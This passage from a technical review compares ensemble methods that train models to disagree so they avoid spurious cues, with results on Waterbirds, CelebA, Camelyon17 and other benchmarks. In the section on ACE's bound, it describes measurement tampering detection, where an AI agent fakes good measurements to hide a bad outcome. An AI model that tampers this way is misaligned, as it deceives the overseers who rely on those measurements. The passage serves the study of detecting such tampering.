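Each method was most accurate at the mix rate that the theory predicts, but changing the rate from 100% to 50% changed accuracy by less than two points. DivDis-Seq matched D-BAT at 100%, where D-BAT should have the advantage. If most of the conflict images showed dark-haired women, as in Daniels and colleagues' version, the low mutual information of the right pair could explain this. The accuracies are also averages, which can hide large changes in a small group such as blond men. The results are stronger evidence that some conflict images are needed than that they must make up an exact proportion.

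Daniels and colleagues ran a broader test on six datasets with complete correlation. Three were simple and balanced: the clustered points, the digits paired with clothing, and the digits paired with vehicles. The others were Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and a two-class version of MultiNLI-CC. They tested mix rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, training each configuration three times. They measured the gain over standard training in classifying both the intended feature and the spurious cue, using test labels to decide which head corresponded to which.

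- ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 10%. Its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose, probably because it left most of the conflict inputs unused.
- ACE with a bound of 0.5 did best at mix rates of 50% and above, and poorly below that.
- DivDis had its best results at 50% and got worse in both directions.
- D-BAT had its best results at 100%, but its median accuracy was low at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues give the same explanation as for ordinary Waterbirds, a first model without a clear preference.

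ACE therefore still depends on the mix rate, but a developer can adjust it with one number. The comparison is limited because ACE's own developers ran it and tuned the weight of the disagreement term only at each dataset's default mix rate, usually close to 50%. They report that the best settings varied little with the mix rate in early experiments.

### Setting ACE's lower bound

Sometimes a developer knows roughly how common conflict inputs are. Daniels and colleagues give an example from AI oversight called measurement tampering detection. Measurements are meant to show whether an AI agent's actions had a good outcome, but in some cases the agent may have tampered with them to hide a bad one. The intended feature is the real outcome, and the spurious cue is that all the measurements look good.

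About 10% of the untrusted examples were fake successes, so the researchers used a bound of 0.1. The agent never tampered when the outcome was good, so they also trained the heads to disagree in only one direction. ACE detected fake successes better than DivDis on both datasets. On one, it came within a percentage point of the best specialised method, which also used the separate measurements on untrusted examples.

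Without such knowledge, the validation loss can help. This is ACE's total loss on held-out labelled and unlabelled inputs, and it requires no labels from the new setting. Suppose the true mix rate is 50%. With a bound of 10%, 30% or 50%, the right pair of heads can disagree confidently on every selected input, so the loss stays low. With a bound of 70%, the two rules agree on at least two in seven of the selected inputs. The heads must then be wrong or unsure on some of these, so the loss rises. The highest bound before this rise is an estimate of the mix rate. Losses can be compared across bounds because ACE averages over the selected inputs, so selecting more of them does not in itself increase the loss.

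Daniels and colleagues tried this on four image datasets. They trained ACE with many combinations of total bound and minimum for each direction of disagreement, and estimated how the validation loss varied across these combinations. The loss was a very strong signal of the mix rate on the two digit datasets and a moderate one on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC.

A developer still has to decide how large a rise in the loss to accept. The researchers chose the highest bound whose loss was within the lowest 20%, defined in one place as a percentile and in another as a share of the range. They call this threshold "somewhat ad-hoc" and acknowledge using the true mix rates and test results to choose it. Computing the validation loss requires no new labels, but the experiments do not show that a developer without such labels could have picked the same threshold. The search also requires many training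 runs.

### Disagreeing over something else

Even with a suitable mix rate, a member can disagree by recognising the unlabelled inputs, as described earlier. In the running example, suppose every unlabelled photograph has a date stamp in the corner and no training photograph does. A second member can fit every training label by following the background on unstamped photographs, and still disagree with the first member on stamped ones.

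The table compares three such rules with a first member that always follows the background. It assumes that the mix rate is 50% and that half the photographs of each kind were taken in the morning and half in the afternoon.

| What the second member does with stamped photographs | Disagreement with the first member | Mutual information | Accuracy on the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the animal | 50% | 0 bits | 100% |
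| Reverses the background rule | 100% | 1 bit | 50% |
| Follows the time of day | 50% | 0 bits | 50% |

D-BAT's loss is lowest for the reversed rule. DivDis penalises the reversed rule, but its loss is the same for the animal and the time of day. With a bound of 50% or less, ACE can reach its minimum loss with any of these three rules. Adjusting the mix rate doesn't fix this, and the model will probably learn whichever rule is easiest.

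Pagliardini et al. and Daniels et al. both acknowledge this weakness. Larger networks find such shortcuts more easily, which partly explains why D-BAT needed a very small α on Camelyon17. In the tampering task, the untrusted examples were also harder in general than the trusted ones, which could make the heads disagree even on untampered examples.

Most of the successful tests were unlikely to reveal this problem. In Waterbirds-CC, for instance, the labelled and unlabelled images come from the same collection and differ mainly in how birds and backgrounds are paired. A developer who collects new photographs at another site, with different cameras and in another season, will not have such closely matched data. Camelyon17 is closer to that situation because staining differs between hospitals, and D-BAT still improved accuracy there.

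Daniels and colleagues suggest, but did not test, penalising differences between the network's internal representations of labelled and unlabelled inputs, which would make it harder to tell which set an input came from. This penalty alone would not select the intended feature, because a network that encodes only the background could also represent the two sets similarly. Pagliardini and colleagues make the same point about coloured digits, where a classifier that uses only colour works the same way on both sets and is still wrong.

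### Unlabelled inputs that differ from the test inputs

Pagliardini and colleagues repeated their experiments with unlabelled images from a different distribution to see what happens without inputs from the new setting. For the digit pairs, they replaced the clothing or vehicle with something from the other classes, so an unlabelled image might show a digit next to a frog. For coloured MNIST, they trained and tested on the digits 0 to 4 and used the digits 5 to 9 in random colours as unlabelled data. For Camelyon17, they used images from a hospital that was in neither the training set nor the test set.

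| Dataset | Standard training | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | D-BAT, different unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 12.3% (27.1% with five digits) | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| MNIST with Fashion-MNIST | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

On MNIST-CIFAR, D-BAT kept only 8 of the 23 points it had gained over standard training. It kept about two thirds of its gain on Camelyon17 and most of it on the clothing pairs. On Office-Home, a single model gained nothing when the unlabelled images were artworks, but the gain had already been negligible.

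The mix rate is undefined for a digit next to a frog, because a frog is neither a car nor a truck. To disagree with a first model that follows the digit, the second model has to respond to something else in the image or reverse the digit rule. What it learns from frogs and cats must then also distinguish cars from trucks. This transfer may be easier with clothing, where simple outlines could be enough, than with vehicles. In coloured MNIST, any digit in an unexpected colour pushes the second model towards using shape, which may be why changing the digits did so little harm.

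### Making the inputs artificially

Another option is to create conflict inputs from the training data. Pagliardini and colleagues tried changing each training input slightly, in whatever way made the two models disagree most. This worked for points in a plane, but they report that it fails for deep networks with complex inputs such as photographs. Changes too small for people to notice can flip such a network's output, so the models can disagree without using different features.

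In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023), Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues instead generated new images with a method called DiffDiv. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into images like those it was trained on. Even when the training images contained only matching combinations of features, the model sometimes produced new combinations, such as a shape in a colour it never had in training.

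Early in training, the diffusion model produced many new combinations of features, but the images were poor. Late in training, it reproduced the training data almost perfectly, and new combinations became rare. The useful images came from a stage in between. On the coloured shapes, the researchers located this stage with a classifier trained on every combination of features, which a developer would not normally have. For other data, they describe signals for deciding when to stop training.

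They then trained ensembles of 100 image classifiers to fit the labels while disagreeing on 3,000 generated images. They tried five measures of disagreement, including mutual information, and repeated the experiment with real images in which the features were uncorrelated. In the standard ensembles, every member relied on the main cue. The table shows, for each dataset, the measure that made the most members stop relying on it. Accuracy is the members' average on held-out images in which the features are still correlated.

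| Dataset (main cue) | Accuracy, standard ensemble | Members leaving the main cue, generated images | Accuracy | Members leaving the main cue, real images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes (colour) | 100% | 11% | about 78.5% | 16% | 72.9% |
| UTKFace (ethnicity) | 92.0% | 23% | 81.6% | 38% | 84.7% |
| CelebA (pale skin) | 85.7% | 9% | 65.0% | 14% | 72.4% |

A developer who plans to choose one member needs only one that is good, so 9 to 23 alternatives out of 100 could be enough. But the two-stage methods require members to fit the labels well, and the lower accuracy shows that many no longer do. Average accuracy on the two-class CelebA task fell to 65.0%. It fell by a similar amount with real images, so the quality of the generated images is not the only cause.

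The shares may also overstate how many members learned another feature. The researchers counted a member as following whichever cue gave it the highest accuracy when the cues conflicted, even if that accuracy was low. The ensembles' accuracy on the neglected cues rose by only about 0.5 to 8 points. With mutual information as the measure, accuracy fell less, but only 6%, 2% and 0% of members left the main cue on the three datasets. Most of the members that switched moved to the next easiest cue (size for the shapes and gender for UTKFace), and hardly any moved to orientation or age.

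The satellite-image method mentioned earlier, *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), makes its inputs by blurring training images. Its developers tested several types of distortion on five independently trained networks. They wanted one that made the networks uncertain and caused them to disagree but kept the general layout of the scene, and medium and strong blur did this best. Adding the disagreement term made the ensemble better at distinguishing unfamiliar aerial images from familiar satellite ones, raising the AUC from 95.1% to 97.1% in one test. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 98%.

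This way of choosing the distortion would not suit a search for the intended feature. If five independently trained networks all relied on the background, they would all classify a cow on sand as a camel with high confidence. A search for inputs on which they disagree would therefore miss the photographs in which the animal and the background indicate different labels.

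## Training models to respond to different parts of the input

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all need unlabelled inputs on which the members can usefully disagree. Teney and colleagues use only the labelled data, on which they compare the models' input gradients, meaning how each model's output responds to small changes in the input. In the running example, the score *c* − 0.5 responds only to the animal, and the score *s* − 0.5 only to the background. A penalty on similar gradients can therefore distinguish the two rules without a photograph of a cow on sand.

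### A penalty on similar gradients

Teney and colleagues train all the members at once. For each training input **h**ₖ and each pair of members, the program takes the gradient of each member's highest class score and computes the dot product of the two gradients. The total loss is

Σᵢ *R*(*g*ᵢ) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇*g*ᵢ(**h**ₖ) · ∇*g*ⱼ(**h**ₖ),

where *R*(*g*ᵢ) is the ordinary training loss of member *i* and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The input **h** can be the image itself or the output of a pretrained network that all members share. Minimising a penalty on gradients requires second derivatives, but the members were small enough for all the experiments to run on one laptop.

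In the running example, the gradients of *c* and *s* are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their dot product is 0. The dot product is 1 for two members that both follow the background, and 2 for "and" with "or", whose gradients are both (1, 1). The pair that contains the intended rule has the lowest penalty of the three.

To explain why different gradients should lead to different predictions, Teney and colleagues use a first-order approximation. Near a training input **h**₀, a member's output is roughly

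*g*(**h**) ≈ *g*(**h**₀) + (**h** − **h**₀) · ∇*g*(**h**₀).

The labels make the first term about the same for all members. The penalty makes the second term differ, so the members' predictions diverge as **h** moves away from **h**₀. For example, both *c* − 0.5 and *s* − 0.5 give a camel on sand a score of 0.5. Changing the sand to grass leaves the first score at 0.5 and lowers the second to −0.5, so the members disagree. The approximation is exact for these linear scores, but the gradient of a deep network can change a lot between a training photograph and a very different one.

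The penalty would also solve the task in which Benoit and colleagues placed labelled points in two opposite quarters of a square. A straight boundary through the centre fits those labels only if it runs through the two unlabelled quarters, at any angle from horizontal to vertical. Of these boundaries, only the horizontal and vertical ones are at right angles to each other, and they are the spurious and intended rules. The penalty needs no unlabelled points, so the mix rate does not matter.

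Teney and colleagues learned after writing their paper that Andrew Ross, Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues had already developed much of this approach. Ross and colleagues call two models locally independent at an input if their predictions vary independently when small random noise is added to it. Models are globally independent on a dataset if every pair is locally independent at every point. By the formula given earlier, the mutual information between two predictions rises from 0 when the cosine of the angle between their gradients is 0 to 0.14 nats at a cosine of 0.5 and 0.83 nats at 0.9 (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Ross and colleagues therefore penalised the cosine, which ignores the gradients' lengths. The dot product also falls when the gradients shrink or point in opposite directions.

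Teney and colleagues first tried training the members one after another, as D-BAT does. On the collages, each new member relied on another pixel of the same digit and never on another block, however many members they trained. Training the members together worked much better. Ross and colleagues told them privately that their own attempts at sequential training had mostly failed too.

### Results on collages and photographs

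On the four-block collages, independently trained networks learned only the digit. Teney and colleagues trained sets of 8 to 96 networks with the penalty, five times each, and reported the best member for each test set.

| Informative block | Trained on that block alone | Best of 8 | Best of 32 | Best of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 99.7% | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| SVHN house number | 89.7% | 82.1% | 81.8% | 84.7% |
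| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 77.4% | 59.6% | 69.2% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-10 vehicle | 68.7% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 61.7% |

In every run, the 32 members together used all four blocks. The best members achieved about 80% of the possible improvement over the 50% expected from guessing on house numbers, 70% on clothing and 59% on vehicles. DivDis scored lower on these three blocks, but it had only four heads.

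The members specialised in different blocks. The best member on house numbers scored 79.3% there, but about 51% when only the digit or only the vehicle was informative. The average member must therefore have done much worse than the best one, although Teney and colleagues reported only the best for the collages. If a quarter of the 32 members used each block, their average on the vehicle test would be about 53%, but more of them relied on the digit or the clothing. Combining the members' predictions does not help much, because most of them respond to blocks that are random in that test. In a later version of the experiment, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad found that simple ensembling failed completely.

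Teney and colleagues also tested the penalty on two image datasets. In the biased activity recognition dataset (BAR), the training images show six activities, each in a typical place, such as climbing on rock. The test images show the same activities elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. The second dataset, PACS, contains seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Models train on three styles and are tested on the fourth, and the figures below are averages over the four choices of test style. For both datasets, the members were small classifiers on top of an image network whose weights were kept fixed.

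| Dataset | 64 members | Average member | Ensemble | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | Independent | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| BAR | Gradient penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| PACS | Independent | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.9% |
| PACS | Gradient penalty | 82.9% | 82.5% | 84.2% |

These gains range from half a point to three points. The best member is only 2.7 points above the average member on BAR and 1.3 points above it on PACS, so the members differ much less on these datasets than on the collages.

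The average member improved, even though more variety could have produced as many worse models as better ones. Teney and colleagues argue that standard training already finds the simplest solution, so any departure from it leads to a more complex one, and on BAR the more complex solutions happen to be better. They stress that this would not hold for every task.

Part of the gain on BAR may have little to do with differences between members. Penalising the size of each model's gradients or output scores raised the best member to 67.0%, almost the same result as the new penalty. The researchers used the BAR test set to choose the strength of every penalty, because they found no reliable way to choose it without those images.

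The best of 64 members, picked using test labels, could also have done well by chance. To check this, Teney and colleagues took the member that did best on the art paintings in PACS and used it to detect horses and people in another dataset, VLCS. Its AUC was 79.7%, compared with 74.6% for the best independently trained member and 76.3% for the best result with any of the other penalties. Its advantage was therefore not just due to chance in the PACS test images.

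### Keeping gradients close to natural variation

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad later repeated the collage experiment with smoother images and a smaller network. Eight members with the original penalty reached 53.5% on house numbers, down from 82.1% in the earlier experiment, and it took 128 members to reach 84.9%. This makes the 33.4% that Lee and colleagues got on Waterbirds-CC less surprising, since they used only two members.

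Maps of the gradients showed the problem was that many members relied on one or a few isolated pixels, which was enough to make their gradients perpendicular. The shrunken collages had 256 pixels, which allowed 256 mutually perpendicular directions, but the images effectively varied in only about 24 ways.

Suppose the input in the running example has a third value, *z*, which is 0 in every natural photograph. The scores *s* + *z* − 0.5 and *s* − *z* − 0.5 have perpendicular gradients, so their penalty is zero. But both equal *s* − 0.5 for every natural photograph, so both follow the background.

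The remedy is a second penalty that keeps gradients close to the data manifold, the much smaller set of inputs that natural images occupy. The researchers first learn this set from unlabelled images, using either principal component analysis, which finds the main straight directions of variation, or a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them and can therefore represent curved sets. They then project each gradient onto the manifold and penalise the squared distance between the gradient and its projection,

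‖proj(∇*f*(**x**)) − ∇*f*(**x**)‖².

In the example, projection removes the *z* component, so each of the two background scores has a penalty of 1. Removing *z* from the scores would eliminate this penalty but make their gradients identical, so one member has to use the animal to satisfy both penalties.

This again requires suitable unlabelled images. For the collages, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad learned the manifold from the training and test images together, which contain every combination of blocks. In the running example, *c* and *s* always change together in the training photographs, so a manifold learned from those alone would have the diagonal as its only direction of natural variation. The penalty would then be 0.5 for *c* or *s* alone, and 0 for a score that mixes them equally. The effect would be weaker with real photographs, which also vary within each class, but a manifold learned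 from completely correlated data could still push members towards mixtures.

Two more steps improve the members after this training. The first, fine-tuning, switches off both penalties and assigns each pixel of each image to the member with the largest gradient there. For the other members, it replaces that pixel with a value from another image. This lets each member become more accurate without going back to relying on the digit.

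The second step merges several members into one. The researchers pick the two members that are most accurate on labelled images from the new setting, keep every pixel that at least one of them uses, and train a new model from scratch on those pixels. They repeat this two or three times, as long as accuracy improves. They call the step distillation, although the new model learns from the original labels instead of the old models' outputs, which distillation usually uses.

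| Informative block | Trained on that block alone | Both penalties, 8 members | After fine-tuning | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 99.9% | 96.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| SVHN house number | 92.4% | 85.1% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 80.8% | 61.1% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 vehicle | 68.6% | 62.1% | 67.4% | 68.5% |

The final scores are almost as high as the network could reach on each block alone. Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. Merging worked best with 24 members, which matches the estimated number of ways in which the images vary, and each member had learned only a fragment of a block. For each of the four test sets, the researchers used labels to select and merge the members that relied on the right block, so the near-perfect scores do not come from a single model that handles all four.

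An experiment on Camelyon17 used 12 linear classifiers trained on features from a frozen network. The best classifier's accuracy at the test hospital was 68.4% with standard training, 74.6% with perpendicular gradients, and 81.6% when the manifold constraint was added. Fine-tuning and merging raised accuracy to 82.5%.

Those figures come from one of ten pretrained networks that the dataset's developers provide. Across all ten, the complete method improved accuracy by 0.9 to 15.1 points, about 7 on average, and final accuracy ranged from 63.7% to 84.3%. The 14-point gain on the first network is one of the two largest. D-BAT and DivDis had reached over 90% on this task, but they trained whole networks, not just final layers.

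Results on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, were mixed. On yes-or-no questions, the accuracy of the best member in a three-model ensemble rose from 67.9% to 68.7% overall and from 66.5% to 72.5% on questions with unusual answers. The members also responded to more varied parts of the images, as the average correlation between their attribution maps fell from 0.68 to 0.59. With all the questions in GQA, there was no comparable improvement, and accuracy on questions with unusual answers fell slightly, from 35.6% to 35.2% or less.

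### Removing used features and separating representations

Another way to make a second model differ is to remove the parts of the input that the first one used. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called OrthoP. The method trains a network with one hidden layer on image features from a frozen network, then finds the few input directions that have the most influence in its first layer. It removes those directions from every input and trains a second network on what remains.

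The first networks depended on very few directions. On Waterbirds, three out of 2,048 were enough. When the researchers combined those three from one image with the rest from another, the network still predicted the first image's label 91.5% of the time, close to its ordinary accuracy of 91.9%. Morwani and colleagues prove that OrthoP makes the two networks use different features in an idealised case where one feature is linear, the others are not, and all vary independently within each class.

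OrthoP only partly separated the networks on real data. On Waterbirds, the less accurate network avoided 2.9% of the more accurate network's mistakes when the two were trained independently, and 14.5% with OrthoP. The correlation between the networks' scores within each class fell only from 0.997 to 0.938. The second network may therefore still have found traces of the same features in the remaining directions. Yunis suspected something similar when barred features reappeared in a different arrangement.

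OrthoP also doesn't distinguish directions that carry information about the bird from those that carry information about the background. If the first network already uses both, deleting its main directions removes part of the intended feature too. In the main experiment with the combined networks, Morwani and colleagues added random noise to the image features, and the OrthoP pair was more robust to it than an independent pair. Adding this noise doesn't test what happens when the background stops matching the bird.

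Leng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification*, penalise similarity between learned representations instead. Their method, DOREEN, trains two networks together and discourages duplicate features in their last hidden layers, both between the networks and within each one. The researchers then combine the two sets of features and train a new final classifier, usually with V-REx, a method that favours rules that work about equally well in several training environments. This removes the need to choose a single member of the ensemble, but it requires training data already divided into environments.

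Leng and colleagues argue that the second network will learn a new feature if doing so lowers the penalty by more than it raises the classification loss. They tested this on three versions of coloured MNIST, a task with two classes of digits and two colours. In the test data, colour matches the label 90%, 50% or 10% of the time, and the table shows the lowest of the three accuracies. The independent networks, the retrained gradient-penalty version and DOREEN all had a new final classifier.

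| Training data | Two independent networks | Gradient penalty, new final classifier | Gradient penalty, one member selected | DOREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour predicts labels better than the digit | 65.4% | 65.3% | 11.5% | 69.6% |
| Digit predicts labels better than colour | 82.5% | 84.0% | 73.2% | 85.6% |
| Colour matches every label | 51.5% | 51.9% | 9.9% | 56.7% |

When Leng and colleagues selected one member trained with the gradient penalty, it scored 11.5% in the first version and 9.9% in the third, even though they used data from the test distribution to select it. Scores this low mean the selected members followed colour. A new classifier trained on the same features did much better, so the features still represented the digit.

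The third version is also a structural failure in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, because fitting the labels as well as possible requires using colour. The digit predicts only 90% of the labels, since some are deliberately wrong. DOREEN's 56.7% is the best result on this version but far below the 90% that a rule based on the digit would reach. None of the methods for training the final classifier could learn to use the digit from the training data alone, so the researchers gave them data from the test distribution.

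On Camelyon17, DOREEN with V-REx averaged 78.0%, compared with 71.6% for standard features. Both figures varied by about seven points between runs, so the difference is uncertain.

### When the representation hides the intended feature

Many of these experiments train only small classifiers on top of a frozen network. If that network represents a cow on sand and a camel on sand identically, no classifier on top of it can separate them, whatever penalty is used in training. Results varied widely across the ten Camelyon17 networks, which shows how much the outcome depends on the frozen network.

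Teney and colleagues answer that the penalty can be applied to complete networks, but that they lacked the computing power to do so. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad suggest using it during pretraining, which would take far more computation. They warn against a less demanding compromise, in which the members share a network that continues to train under the penalty. That network could copy the background into two separate channels, with each member using one of them. The members' gradients would then be perpendicular even though both members still relied on the background. Something like this may have happened in Leng and colleagues' comparison, where the members were final layers on a shared network.

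However, frozen networks often retain more information than their predictions suggest. Leng and colleagues took features from a network trained in the standard way on Camelyon17 and fitted a new final classifier to labelled images from outside the training hospitals. Accuracy reached 95.1%, compared with 71.6% for V-REx trained only on data from the training hospitals, so the standard network had evidently retained information about tumours that transferred well.

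Cues are harder to separate when they share pixels, as an animal's shape and colour do. In the collages, each cue has its own block, so perpendicular gradients naturally lead to different cues. Suppose instead that one pixel shows only the background, *s*, and a second shows the sum of the animal and the background, *c* + *s*. A member that follows the background has the gradient (1, 0). To follow the animal, another member must subtract the first pixel from the second, so its gradient is (−1, 1). The squared cosine between these gradients is 0.5, which gives a mutual information of 0.35 nats. A member that uses only the second pixel has the gradient (0, 1) and incurs no penalty, but it implements a mixture such as "*c* or *s*". The penalty on squared cosines therefore favours a pair that lacks the intended rule. The original dot product would favour the right pair here, because it is −1,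 but if the background darkened the second pixel instead of brightening it, the dot product for the right pair would be +1.

In their experiments on photographs, Teney and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing gradients across the channels of a pretrained network instead of across pixels. Two cues in the same place can then have perpendicular gradients if the network represents them in different channels. They did not test on coloured digits because the usual version stores colour in separate input channels, which makes the cues unrealistically easy to separate.

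A reviewer asked whether every member of the ensemble could end up as a mixture of simple and complex patterns. Teney and colleagues agreed that they could not guarantee a meaningful separation. Citing Ross and colleagues, they say that with enough members, none can be split further into simpler functions that are locally independent. This claim concerns small changes to whatever representation the members receive. A rule such as "follow the animal" may not be one of the simple functions in that representation.

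## Why disagreement needs help from architecture and pretraining

A disagreement penalty rewards members for giving different answers on the unlabelled inputs, whether or not any of the answers are right. In the running example, only four rules fit the training data, because each input has just two yes-or-no properties. A photograph has thousands of pixels, and a large neural network can treat almost every photograph as a separate case, so members can disagree in far more ways.

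### Counting the possible labellings

With two classes, there are 2ⁿ ways to label *n* unlabelled inputs. A flexible enough network can produce any of these labellings and still fit the training data, because the training labels constrain its outputs only on the training inputs. The 1,199 unlabelled images in Waterbirds-CC have about 10³⁶¹ possible labellings.

Nearly all of these labellings are useless. A labelling picked at random would be right on about half of the images. Two random labellings would also agree with each other on about half, so their mutual information would be close to zero, which is the target in DivDis.

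Benoit and colleagues prove that a large and very diverse ensemble may contain nothing useful. According to their Proposition 2, for *n* unlabelled inputs and any correct labelling, there is a set of 2*n* − 1 rules in which any two agree on at most half of the inputs and no rule is more than 50% accurate.

Suppose that *n* is four and all four unlabelled photographs show camels, so the correct labelling is 1111. The seven rules could then label the photographs as follows:

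0000, 1010, 0101, 1100, 0011, 1001, 0110.

The first labelling gets every photograph wrong, and each of the others gets two right. Any two of the seven agree on two photographs or on none. For example, 1010 and 1100 agree on the first and last, while 1010 and 0101 never agree. Some of the labellings could correspond to meaningful rules. If the first and third photographs show sand, 1010 is "follow the background", and if the first two were taken in the morning, 1100 is "follow the time of day". An ensemble of seven could therefore be as diverse as the proposition requires without any member doing better than guessing.

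Together with 1111, these labellings form a Hadamard code, a set of 2*n* strings of length *n* in which any two differ in at least half of their positions. The proof flips the same positions in every string of such a code until one string matches the correct labelling. Flipping a position in two strings does not change whether they match there, so any two strings still differ in the same number of positions. Benoit and colleagues state the result for any *n*, but these codes exist only for certain lengths, including every power of two. They also prove a version for *q* classes, where *q* is prime and *n* is a power of *q*, in which no rule is right more than 1/*q* of the time.

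DivDis's class-balancing term would not solve the problem. If we flip the last two positions, the correct labelling becomes 1100, with two camels and two cows. The term would then penalise two of the wrong rules, 0000 and 1111, but not the other five, which put two photographs in each class and are at most 50% accurate.

The difficulty mostly disappears if the members can represent only a few kinds of rule. Lee and colleagues trained 20 DivDis heads on points in a square and restricted each head to a straight boundary. Together, the heads covered the range of straight boundaries that fit the labels. Those that pass through the centre span only 90 degrees, so if 20 were evenly spaced across that range, one would always be within about 2.4 degrees of the correct boundary and would agree with it on at least 98% of the square. Neural networks that classify photographs can represent far more kinds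 of rule.

### Why training finds sensible rules anyway

Proposition 2 shows that a useless set of rules exists, but not that training would find it. In practice, DivDis and D-BAT have done much better than guessing on several datasets, using ensembles of only two members. This is probably due to simplicity bias, which leads the second model to learn the rule that is next easiest for the network to learn after the first model's rule.

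Benoit and colleagues tested this idea with the agreement score, a measure of how well a labelling suits a network. Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022), in *Task Discovery*, define it as

AS = E[ share of new images *x* with *f*₁(*x*) = *f*₂(*x*) ],

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are two networks trained on the same labelled images from different random starts, and E is the average over such pairs. If the network can find a pattern in the labels, both copies usually extend it to new images in the same way. If there is no such pattern, they agree only about half the time. The score needs no labels for the new images, but a high score does not mean that the networks are right, since both could have learned the same spurious cue.

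Atanov and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 20 labellings that split the ten classes into two groups of five, and 20 that gave each image a random label. The networks fitted both kinds perfectly, but they agreed with each other on new images far more often with the first kind. This result held for three architectures. The random labellings are a fair sample of all possible labellings, so labellings that produce high agreement must be rare. However, an automated search found many others that do, including one that seemed to depend on the background, so networks can agree on a labelling that doesn't match any category people had in mind.

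Benoit and colleagues then calculated agreement scores for the rules that D-BAT and DivDis had found. They labelled images with each rule, trained new networks on those labels and measured how often the networks agreed. For comparison, they used a labelling that was correct on the training images and random on the rest.

| Labelling | CIFAR-10: agreement score | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Waterbirds: agreement score | Waterbirds: worst-group accuracy |
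|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random on new images | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT, no pretraining | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis, no pretraining | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |
| D-BAT, pretrained | – | – | 0.86 | 59.1% |
| DivDis, pretrained | – | – | 0.86 | 81.3% |

All of the learned rules score about as high as the correct labels, so the penalty did not push the members into arbitrary answers. This is partly expected, because a network's outputs are usually easier for a similar network to learn than random labels are. But a natural rule can still be wrong, as the accuracy columns show. Without pretraining, both methods did poorly. Pretraining on ImageNet hardly changed the agreement scores, but it raised DivDis's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 28.9% to 81.3%.

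### Changing the network

If the members learn whatever suits the network, the choice of network should matter a great deal. Benoit and colleagues tested this by running both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. The architectures were ResNet50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Two combinations had no pretraining, and the other eight used pretraining on ImageNet, either with its labels (supervised) or without them (self-supervised). The table shows six of the ten. Each ensemble had two members, and the D-BAT figures are for the second member.

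| Network | Waterbirds-CC: standard | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: standard | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet50, supervised | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ResNet50, self-supervised (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ViT, supervised | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
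| ViT, self-supervised (MAE) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT, self-supervised (DINO) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |

The supervised ResNet50 did best on Waterbirds-CC, and the supervised ViT did best on Office-Home. On Waterbirds-CC, the best network beat the second best in worst-group accuracy by 10.5 points with D-BAT and 21.1 points with DivDis. On Office-Home, the gaps in average accuracy were 17.3 points with D-BAT and 14.8 points with DivDis.

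Waterbirds-CC gives much better evidence than Office-Home that the effect of disagreement training depends on the network. On Office-Home, the best two networks were already 14.7 points apart after standard training, and D-BAT added only 3.3 points to the best one, so most of that gap does not come from disagreement. On Waterbirds-CC, the supervised ResNet50 and ViT scored similarly after standard training, at 30.1% and 33.1%. DivDis then raised the ResNet50's score by 40 points and lowered the ViT's by 10.

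A developer could not have predicted these results from ImageNet accuracy. The MAE version of the ViT had the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning but was never the best choice here. DINO came third on ImageNet, yet DivDis reached only about 10% with it on both datasets.

DivDis with ResNet50 also scored 12 points below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported on Waterbirds-CC with the same pretraining. Benoit and colleagues turned off DivDis's usual random changes to the training images to make the comparison with D-BAT fair, and they used a different build of the dataset. Either difference could explain the lower score.

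### Adding more members

Benoit and colleagues tested whether a larger ensemble can compensate for a poorly suited network. For each method and dataset, they took the second-best network and increased the number of ensemble members from two to five. The table gives the accuracy of the best member.

| Dataset and method | 2 members | 3 | 4 | 5 | Best network, 2 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 67.7% |
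| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
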